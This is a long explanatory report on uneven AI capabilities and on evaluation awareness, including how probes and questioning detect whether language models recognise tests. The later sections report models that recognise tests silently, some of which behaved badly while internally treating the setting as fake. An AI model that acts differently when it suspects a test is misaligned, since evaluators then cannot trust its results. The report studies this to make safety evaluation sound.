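Morris and colleagues propose measuring a model's jaggedness relative to human scores. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap the result, z, at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z values across tasks, so a model with the same z on every task scores zero. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47, which give an index of 0.91.

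Individual people are uneven too. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.4 in people, which is typical. The gap between a person's two standardized scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6), or about 1.1. About one person in ten has a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 170 has one as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The comparison is rough, because the mathematics baseline came from experts and two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. Also, because of the limit of 3, a model far beyond people at everything would have a gap of zero even if its lead were much larger on some tasks than on others.

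### Three tests from the clinic

Neuropsychologists use tests that isolate particular mental abilities in patients. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, from March 2026, adapts three of these tests for ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. All ten accept images, so each test has a text version and a picture version.

Raven's Progressive Matrices measures reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The model gets a three-by-three grid with one empty cell and must infer the rules along the rows and columns to fill it.

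In the spatial working memory test, the model opens boxes one at a time to look for hidden tokens. Each time it finds one, another appears in a box that has not yet held that kind of token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, so the model must find 24 tokens to finish. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced in proportion to avoidable mistakes such as reopening a box that earlier results show is empty.

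In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the model matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the model took, so even a perfect player nearly always loses some marks while finding the rule.

The models saw a record of all their earlier moves at every turn. Eleven people took the box and card tests both with and without such a record. The table gives their scores out of 100 on the hard versions, with the record. The human figure for the picture matrices comes from earlier research.

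| Test | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices, pictures | 81 | 40 | 28 | 10 | 49 |
| Boxes, text | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 76 |
| Boxes, pictures | 96 | 79 | 63 | under 1 | 14 |
| Cards, text | 83 | 78 | 82 | 83 | 23 |
| Cards, pictures | 81 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 7 |

The leading models matched or beat people on tests given in text. On the multiple-choice text matrices, nine people averaged 43% and GPT-5 scored 54%. Some models did much worse with images. Grok 4.1 Fast sorted cards as well as people when the cards were described in text, but it scored 8 when it saw them as images. People scored about the same on the box test in either format, but they found the matrices much harder in text.

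A high score on one test also did little to predict a high score on another. Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, was the best of the ten at picture matrices and the second worst at the text version of the hard card test. Across the ten models, scores on the picture matrices were almost unrelated to the average of 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), although the combined score on all three clinical tests correlated strongly with that average (r = 0.86).

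People and models also made different mistakes. The participants blamed their errors on the box test on forgetting which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 90 to 98 when they had a record of their moves. The models always had that record and still made errors. The researchers conclude that people have trouble remembering the state of the task, while models have trouble using information they already have. For the strongest models, this holds only with pictures. GPT-5 made no mistakes in the text version, and adding text to the pictures raised its score from 63 to 99, though the text contained no new information. The weaker models had a broader problem. When they sorted cards from pictures, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out.

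These results come from a small number of young adults, and each model took the matrix tests only once. Still, a difference as large as the one between 83 and 8 does not depend on the exact human average.

### A profile across ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test scores, and makes each worth 10 points.

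GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got the full 10 points in both mathematics and reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning, including the one point available for planning. It got 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and recall of stored knowledge, and 3 for speed. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had in 2023. A person who could do calculus but remember nothing from yesterday would have a neurological disorder. A model with this profile can do a lot within one session, but it has to rely on notes for a job that lasts weeks.

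The profile is less reliable than its total score suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adapting to unstated rules, and named the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test as an example of a test for this ability. In the neuropsychological evaluation, GPT-5 sorted the cards about as well as people, though the two groups ran the model in different modes and presented the task differently. The ten categories may also not suit a machine, because they are based on differences between people. Hou and colleagues found that similar categories did not reliably help predict models' scores.

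*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses another weakness, the lack of a proper human sample. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental faculties, then rating each system against the human scores, from below the median to the 99th percentile. Its example profiles are hypothetical.

### Making a plan

Researchers in automated planning define a problem precisely by writing the starting situation, the goal and the available actions in a formal language. A valid plan is any sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the planner must rearrange blocks into given stacks, moving only blocks that have nothing on top of them. A program checks every step, so a plan that sounds sensible but doesn't work is marked wrong.

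In 2023 language models were bad at planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, but only 0 to 9% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Disguised names make no difference to ordinary planning software, so the drop suggested that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns rather than working out what the actions did.

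That result is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and planning programs on 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools. The planning programs, including winners of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

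| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains even when their names were random, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names changed. It also needed far more computing power than the planning programs, which often finish within seconds on one processor. The test accepted any valid plan, and planning programs remain well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

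GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems and GPT-5 solved 205, which is good evidence that reasoning and planning can improve together. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because OpenAI trained it on problems that require reasoning. Other things also changed between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

But planning ability is itself uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems in one domain, where the best program solved 31. In another domain, Rovers, it solved 16 and the best program solved 34. Results also vary between models. On an older and easier set of problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% without help. GPT-5-mini solved 77%, and its results varied widely between types of problem. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than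 with the paper's method, which uses a formal planning language and solved every problem in three of the four sets.

### Carrying it out and recovering from mistakes

In a planning test, every action works as described, the model knows the whole situation from the start, and a checker evaluates the plan once, after it is finished. Someone doing a real job also has to carry out the plan, notice when a step has failed, and recover, so a model could be excellent at making plans but poor at these other skills.

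An agent's ability to recover from errors can greatly affect whether it finishes a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of cases, or 37%. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and success rises to 90%. The agent's planning and its skill at each step are the same in both cases.

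The card test gives some evidence about recovery, since a player has to drop a rule when the feedback turns negative and then keep to the new one. The strongest models did this as well as people, and the weaker ones did not, at least with pictures. Toner describes a failure in a less tidy setting, an online experiment called AI Village, where a Gemini model had the job of selling merchandise through a web shop. It made some sales, then wrote a blog post reporting technical faults, including a publish button that did not respond. According to an editor's note, nearly all of these faults happened because the model clicked in the wrong place. A wrong diagnosis like this prevents recovery, because the agent looks for a fault in the website instead of correcting its own clicks.

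The Remote Labor Index tests planning, execution and recovery together. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Gemini 3 Pro met this standard on 1.25% of projects. The same model solved 233 planning problems, one fewer than the best program, and sorted cards as well as people. Some patients with frontal brain damage similarly did well on a tower puzzle but poorly at planning a trip, though the causes may differ. Freelance projects also require skills that no planning test covers, and a single pass mark does not show whether planning, execution or recovery failed.

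### Near-perfect mathematics and unfinished projects

The contrast is sharper in later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The same model scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, almost twice the next-highest score in the table.

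AI agents' success also varies between tasks within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how the company's coding agents speed up its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

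| Task | System | Score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Solving a mathematics problem |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | A project at least as good as a professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | The same |
| Monitoring training runs | OpenAI's agents | 79% | Finishing without human help |
| Writing serving code | OpenAI's agents | 25% | Finishing without human help |

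Each percentage in this table depends on how hard the tasks are, so the table doesn't show that mathematics is the model's strongest ability. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, the result depends only on the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model scores about 98% on a benchmark 3.7 units below its capability and about 21% on one 1.3 units above it. A model that is equally capable in every area could therefore get both of GPT-6 Astra's scores.

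Those scores are a sign of jaggedness because the freelance projects are much harder for GPT-6 Astra than the Tier 4 problems, while the reverse is true for people. Professionals do projects like these for a living, but most people could not solve any of the Tier 4 problems.

The standards of success differ too. A freelance project fails if one important part is wrong. If every project had ten independent parts, Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% would correspond to getting about 92% of the parts right, and GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% to about 85%. The gap between the models would then be small, and both would get most of the parts right. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, so the success rate in OpenAI's figures would fall if they chose harder tasks, even if the agents stayed the same. Results on the Remote Labor Index also depend on how much effort the model is allowed to spend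 and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

Comparisons within one source are safer. OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long they would take a person. In October the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If an agent had the same risk of fatal error in every hour of work, its success rate on tasks twice as long would be 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, well below the actual 35%. In March the agents finished 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, when a constant risk would have given 5%. So failures do not just build up with time. Agents may recover from many of their mistakes, or they may be able to do some kinds of task at either length and unable to do others at either length. The gap between 79% and 25% fits the second explanation, because it is far larger than the gap between short and long tasks.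 But the bands are based on estimates of human effort, and serving code may involve longer tasks than monitoring does.

### Four proposed causes

Toner suggests four reasons why AI might stay better at some tasks than others. Success is easy to check on some tasks and hard to check on others. Some jobs come with all their context in writing, while others depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In some settings, people are trying to make the system fail, and some work is physical.

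Her argument about checking rests on reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable score to reward. Mathematics and code provide one, but the results of a business strategy may not be known for years. FrontierMath and the planning tests fit this argument well, since their results can be marked right or wrong and models improved very quickly on both. The Remote Labor Index, where success means matching a professional's work, fits too. OpenAI's figures do not fit, because the agents did far better at monitoring training runs than on serving code, even though it is easier to test whether code runs fast and gives correct output than to judge whether someone has monitored a run well. The picture matrices do not fit either, since each has one correct answer and the best model still got less than half of them right. Easy checking makes it possible to train for a task, but developers also have to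 choose to do so.

Context explains some of the same results. Toner's example of a job with unwritten context is a colleague's work managing grants at Georgetown. The colleague deals with several awkward web portals and some outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. A mathematics problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it. A training run produces logs that an agent can read, which may be why monitoring goes well. Serving code is also text, but making it work well may depend on how a particular company's machines behave, and that knowledge may be mostly in engineers' heads. This would explain the 25%, though the published figures don't confirm it. But having the context is not enough if it comes in a form the model handles badly. In the box test, GPT-5 had the complete record of its moves and still made mistakes with pictures.

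Hostile settings cannot explain any of the gaps in the table, because nobody was trying to sabotage the mathematics problems, the freelance projects or OpenAI's research. But a system that succeeds 79% of the time among cooperative colleagues might do much worse where strangers can give it misleading instructions.

Physical work can't account for these gaps either, since all the tasks are done on a computer, but it probably explains why AI lags in laboratories and workshops. Toner describes her husband's chemistry research, where he builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. AI is improving in this area too. On a test of robot control, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But the robots are simulated, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard.

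Difficulty with images mattered more than anything else in the clinical tests. Toner doesn't list it as a cause, though her example of the crossing lines points to it. By late 2026, this difficulty no longer explained the differences between leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on a test of reading charts and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, but Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects.

### Gaps that close, and gaps that open

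The argument that jaggedness is temporary is based on how fast AI systems have improved at their weak skills. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety later measured 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The newer runs used better scaffolding, so better models explain only part of the rise, though this hardly matters to users. Planning went from a well-known weakness to a strength in under three years, and the jaggedness index fell between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro because the weaker skill improved more.

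The same figures also show a gap opening. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and the best on the Remote Labor Index three months later was 2.5%. Little more than a year after that, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only about 20% on the Remote Labor Index. Because no score can exceed 100%, the Remote Labor Index score will now tend to catch up and the gap will appear to close, though by then harder tests may show a new one.

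Toner mentions two common reasons for expecting the unevenness to disappear. Once AI can do everything a remote worker does, employers can replace the person with it. And once AI can do AI research, it can fix its own weaknesses. She accepts that either might be right. OpenAI's report complicates the argument about research, because research is a collection of tasks that agents do unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. If serving code holds back the rest of the research, progress will depend on how fast people can write that code. This limit weakens as the agents improve, and their success rate on the longer tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

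Toner argues that a gap between AI systems' abilities matters for risk even if it closes within a year or two, because what happens in the meantime affects who gains power and how people develop the next systems. She is replying to the argument that if AI systems will soon be good at everything, the order in which they gain abilities changes only the schedule, and safety plans should assume the end point. But if AI becomes useful for safety research or for defending computer networks before it can carry out long operations by itself, for example, people have time to prepare. She argues for pushing such uses forward now, because nobody can count on them to arrive first.

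A temporary gap is a much weaker reason to leave out precautions. Suppose a company had decided in October 2025 that its agents needed little supervision because the best of them completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, the best completed 41.3%. More than half of that improvement came between two consecutive versions of one model, Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Fable 5.2 (41.3%), so even an annual review could have come too late. Anyone relying on such a gap would have to measure it again with every new model.

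An AI system can be dangerous in one area even if it does poorly in others. Fable 5.2 still fails most of the freelance projects, but Anthropic blocks or limits its answers in parts of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because it judges the model capable enough there to help someone mount a wide-reaching cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

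## Do more capable AI systems know more about their own situation?

Standard benchmarks hardly measure situational awareness, so researchers have built separate tests of whether the best models also know what they are and when someone is testing them. Most of these check whether a model can tell a test from real use, because test results mean little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

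### Four parts of the trait

The simplest part of situational awareness is knowing facts about oneself. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes Laine and colleagues' 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. The model answers a question, then states in a separate turn whether it was able to answer correctly. Separating the turns reduces the first answer's influence on the self-assessment.

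Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A tester can show the model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test.

A model may also infer its circumstances from indirect evidence. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained models on a written description of a test, without any worked examples, and the models could then pass it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites later work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe their own habits, such as taking risky decisions, though nobody had trained them to do so.

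Finally, a model may use any of this knowledge without being prompted. Unprompted use is partly a propensity, unlike the other three parts, which are capabilities. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, are most concerned with unprompted use, and some accounts of AI danger depend on it. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted the text it was asked about as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

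### Why people have all four and a model may not

Someone taking an exam can see the hall, feel the chair, and remember registering and travelling there, so they would know they were taking an exam even if the question paper were blank. Their body and continuous memory supply nearly all of their situational awareness at once, which is why healthy adults rarely have one part of it without the others.

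A language model starts each conversation with the same fixed internal values and the text or images in the prompt. It remembers earlier conversations only if software puts notes about them in the prompt. Everything else it knows about itself has to come from training, and most training text is older than the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September 2026 but gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June. Developers can add facts about the model in later training or in the prompt, but these facts don't teach it to recognise a test.

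A model can recognise a test only if the text contains clues. A pupil's homework question can match a benchmark question word for word, and then no model, however capable, could tell which one it had been given. A score for evaluation awareness therefore depends on how realistic the tests are as well as on the model.

### Measuring a signal inside a model

Researchers usually report evaluation awareness as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every conversation a score, with higher scores for those that look more like tests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three tests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three real uses score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the test scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs,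 and the AUROC is 0.78.

The detector can be the model's own answer or a probe, which reads the model's internal state. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. To build a probe for one layer, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that suggest a test or real use. They then calculate

v = average state for tests − average state for real use.

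For a new prompt, the probe multiplies each number in the model's state by the matching number in the vector v and adds up the results. A high total means that the state resembles those produced by the test prompts. The probe shows that someone with access to the model's internal state could tell tests from real use, but not that the model itself uses the difference.

### The dispute over a scaling law

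Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that this internal signal grows with model size according to a power law. They studied 15 open models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values in the network. They built their probes from 203 prompts and tested them on 400 questions from SAD. In a power law,

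signal = c × Nᵏ,

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in size then multiplies the signal by the same amount, which would let researchers forecast the evaluation awareness of models that don't exist yet. The signal here is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. It cannot exceed 0.5, so any such law must eventually break down.

The evidence for a law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues report a total of 15 models, but they list only ten for the four families in the main analysis: five Gemma 3 models, two each from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a curve within a family. They also tested Qwen 2.5 models but left them out of the main analysis because the results looked anomalous and earlier research had found benchmark material in Qwen's training data. The signal in the Qwen models did not increase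 with size, so the law does not hold for every family they tested.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back and tested more model sizes per family. He used the same 400 questions and a similar probe. He also asked each model directly whether each question came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct answers |
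|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 52% |

As the models get larger, the signal rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, and falls at every step in Gemma 2. With 400 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so a difference between two models needs to be about 0.07 before it is unlikely to be luck. The drop between Qwen's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models is that large, as is the whole decline in Gemma 2. Qwen's later recovery, from 0.690 to 0.754, is slightly smaller than that.

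Manek also checked whether Qwen had seen the test questions in training. He gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the original. Qwen's continuations were no closer to the original than those of the other model families. Every model was also worse at predicting the words of these questions than the words of similar questions, whereas memorisation would have made it better. These checks would not detect more general exposure to writing about AI tests.

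Both studies have serious weaknesses. They rely on one test set and on small open models, and each reports the score from whichever layer did best on the test, which inflates the scores. Manek, an independent researcher working alone, tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, so he did not show that the signal fails to grow in their models. Qwen 2.5 is the only model family in both studies, and it didn't follow the law in either.

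*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 37 open models from seven families on classifying 500 conversations and found a weak trend toward better results in larger models. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no reliable difference. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

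Some of that ability probably comes from recognizing a format. Nayan and colleagues ran another experiment in which both tests and real requests could look like either benchmark questions or casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. One Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format a test. Manek's probes may have a similar problem. In the two largest Qwen models, the signal was strongest after only 2 or 3% of the layers. He suggests that large models may encode the overall context early, but such an early signal could also mean that the probe is detecting the wording of the prompt.

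### One name for several abilities

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model's skill at classifying conversations was almost unrelated to the strength of its internal signal (−0.11) and to its score when format was no longer a clue (−0.18). With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the researchers could have missed modest correlations. They would have detected correlations as strong as those between standard benchmarks, where the typical correlation is above 0.7.

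Only one correlation was significant, and it was strong (−0.79). Models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers less when the researchers presented a harmful request as hypothetical, real or graded. Model size did not explain this link. The correlation links a capability to a propensity, but it doesn't show that recognising tests makes a model's answers more consistent.

Weak correlations between measures of the same trait make it harder to claim that the whole trait increases with general capability. They also help explain the scaling dispute, because a study of internal signals and a study of answers may measure different things.

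### Information that does not reach the answer

Manek also found that information inside a model often does not show in its answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.792 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model's own answers were right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

An AUROC can be roughly converted into a percentage of correct answers. If probe scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.792 would allow about 72% correct answers. By this calculation, nine of the 11 models scored about 5 to 28 percentage points below what their probes allowed. The smallest Gemma 2 model got 77% right when its probe allowed only 69%, so a probe can miss information that a model uses.

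The largest gap was in the smallest Llama model, which had the strongest internal signal of all but answered at chance. Part of the gap may be due to trouble following instructions, since only 60% of the model's replies were in a usable form. Manek also used just one wording of the question, and another might have produced better answers.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at whether models mention being tested when they aren't asked about it. They gave six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. Another model rated how much awareness of a test each answer showed. Probes separated tests from real use in every model, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt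 correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the answer mentioned a test.

The study's design partly explains that low correlation. All 1,000 prompts came from the same test, so the probe had no examples of real use to distinguish them from, and remarks about testing were rare. A model may also recognise a test but have no reason to mention it. Manek's result is stronger evidence of a gap, because his models had to answer whether they were seeing a test or real use and still got it wrong.

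Heidari and colleagues also traced where the signal comes from, using copies of two Olmo 3 models saved at several stages of training. The signal was already present after pretraining, grew when developers trained the models on example answers, and then stayed about the same. Remarks about testing also rose from 0.9% of answers to 6.1% in the larger model. So web text seems to be enough to give a model some sense of what a test looks like, and later training strengthens it.

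### What happens in frontier models

The largest model in the scaling dispute had 70 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including leading closed ones whose internal states outsiders cannot read. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. The score for a record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. To give every model a fair chance, they used a fifth of the data to choose the questions that worked best for each one.

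| Company | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 0.80 | GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |

All three companies' newer models have a higher AUROC than their older ones. This is the best evidence that evaluation awareness rises with capability at the frontier, though the scores also reflect writing style. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when it should have accounted for none.

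The newer models were also trained on more recent text, which probably contained more discussion of AI tests. As with coding and translation in the earlier example, two abilities can rise together because both improve with time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 belong to the same generation and scored almost the same, although Opus is Anthropic's more capable line. We would expect similar scores if they depended on the date of the training text rather than on capability, but one pair of models isn't enough to show this.

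Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. Laboratories' system cards mostly report how often models mention testing without being asked, and those rates do not follow capability closely. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a striking leap in benchmark scores. Comments about being tested rose by about 30% from Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card's findings, Anthropic attributed this rise more to extra refusals and their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more such comments than in earlier models, although Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable. In September, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) beat its predecessor on most capability tests, but its rate of comments was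 in line with previous models.

A model's comments are also an incomplete record of what it has recognised. In Mythos Preview, internal signs of suspecting a test appeared in about 29% of transcripts, according to the same summary. Of individual turns, 6.5% had only an internal sign, 0.8% had only a comment, and 0.3% had both. The two occurred together about four times as often as they would by chance, so they are related, but the model mentioned testing in fewer than one in 20 of the turns with an internal sign.

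Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 also recognised some tests without saying so. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a user through many months of emotional difficulty. When Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal states into text, the text described the conversation as a graded exercise, though neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. The model behaved well in that conversation, but in other cases it behaved badly even though the tool's output indicated that it took the setting to be fake. Recognising a test therefore does not determine how a model will behave in it. Anthropic looked mainly at transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so these cases do not show how often this happens.

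Evidence from training runs is also mixed. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which comments about testing rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3, during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, began to reason about how it would be graded. In Mythos 5.1, by contrast, such reasoning was common in long coding tasks from the start of reinforcement learning and increased little afterwards. It appeared in only about 5% of the exercises meant to shape the model's values and conduct.

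Capability and awareness did rise together in OpenAI's latest models. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, noted higher rates of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise advises readers to interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

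More capable frontier models are probably better at recognising tests, at least across generations. The power law did not hold in small open models, but this is weak evidence against the trend, because the signals in those models were faint and partly reflected format. Whether a model mentions or acts on what it has recognised depends much more on its training and the particular test than on its general capability. Other parts of situational awareness, such as knowing one's own limits, have not been measured in a comparable series across frontier models, so a high score for recognising tests should not be treated as a measure of them.

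## Do more capable AI systems pursue goals more consistently?

Benchmark scores reflect both ability and effort, so they can't show whether more capable AI systems are more goal-directed. Researchers need a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't automatically rise with ability.

Pursuing a goal consistently can also mean reaching the same outcome on every attempt. A model could use its abilities fully and still get different results each time, so researchers have measured this kind of consistency separately.

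### Scoring a model against its own ability

Everitt and colleagues compare a model's result with the result that its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result).

The random result is what an agent gets by choosing actions at random. The full-use result is what the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A model scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully and 0 if it does no better than chance.

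In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, the two tallest would average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures a little inaccurately, so that it could average 16.8 cm with full effort, but its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then

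(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67.

The model achieved two-thirds of the improvement over chance that its abilities would allow. Its towers are less than 5% shorter than the best possible ones, so comparing only their heights would miss most of the shortfall.

The full-use result is what a model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the larger task as in the small one. Nobody can observe this directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by simulation. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves that error. They first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded how far off it was. The simulation then added errors of the size the model had made to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average over many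 simulations is the estimate of the full-use result.

This method assumes that models try harder at short tasks than at long ones. If a model doesn't try hard enough even with a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the example, if full effort would have given 17 cm, the correct score would be 0.60.

### Eight models and a set of blocks

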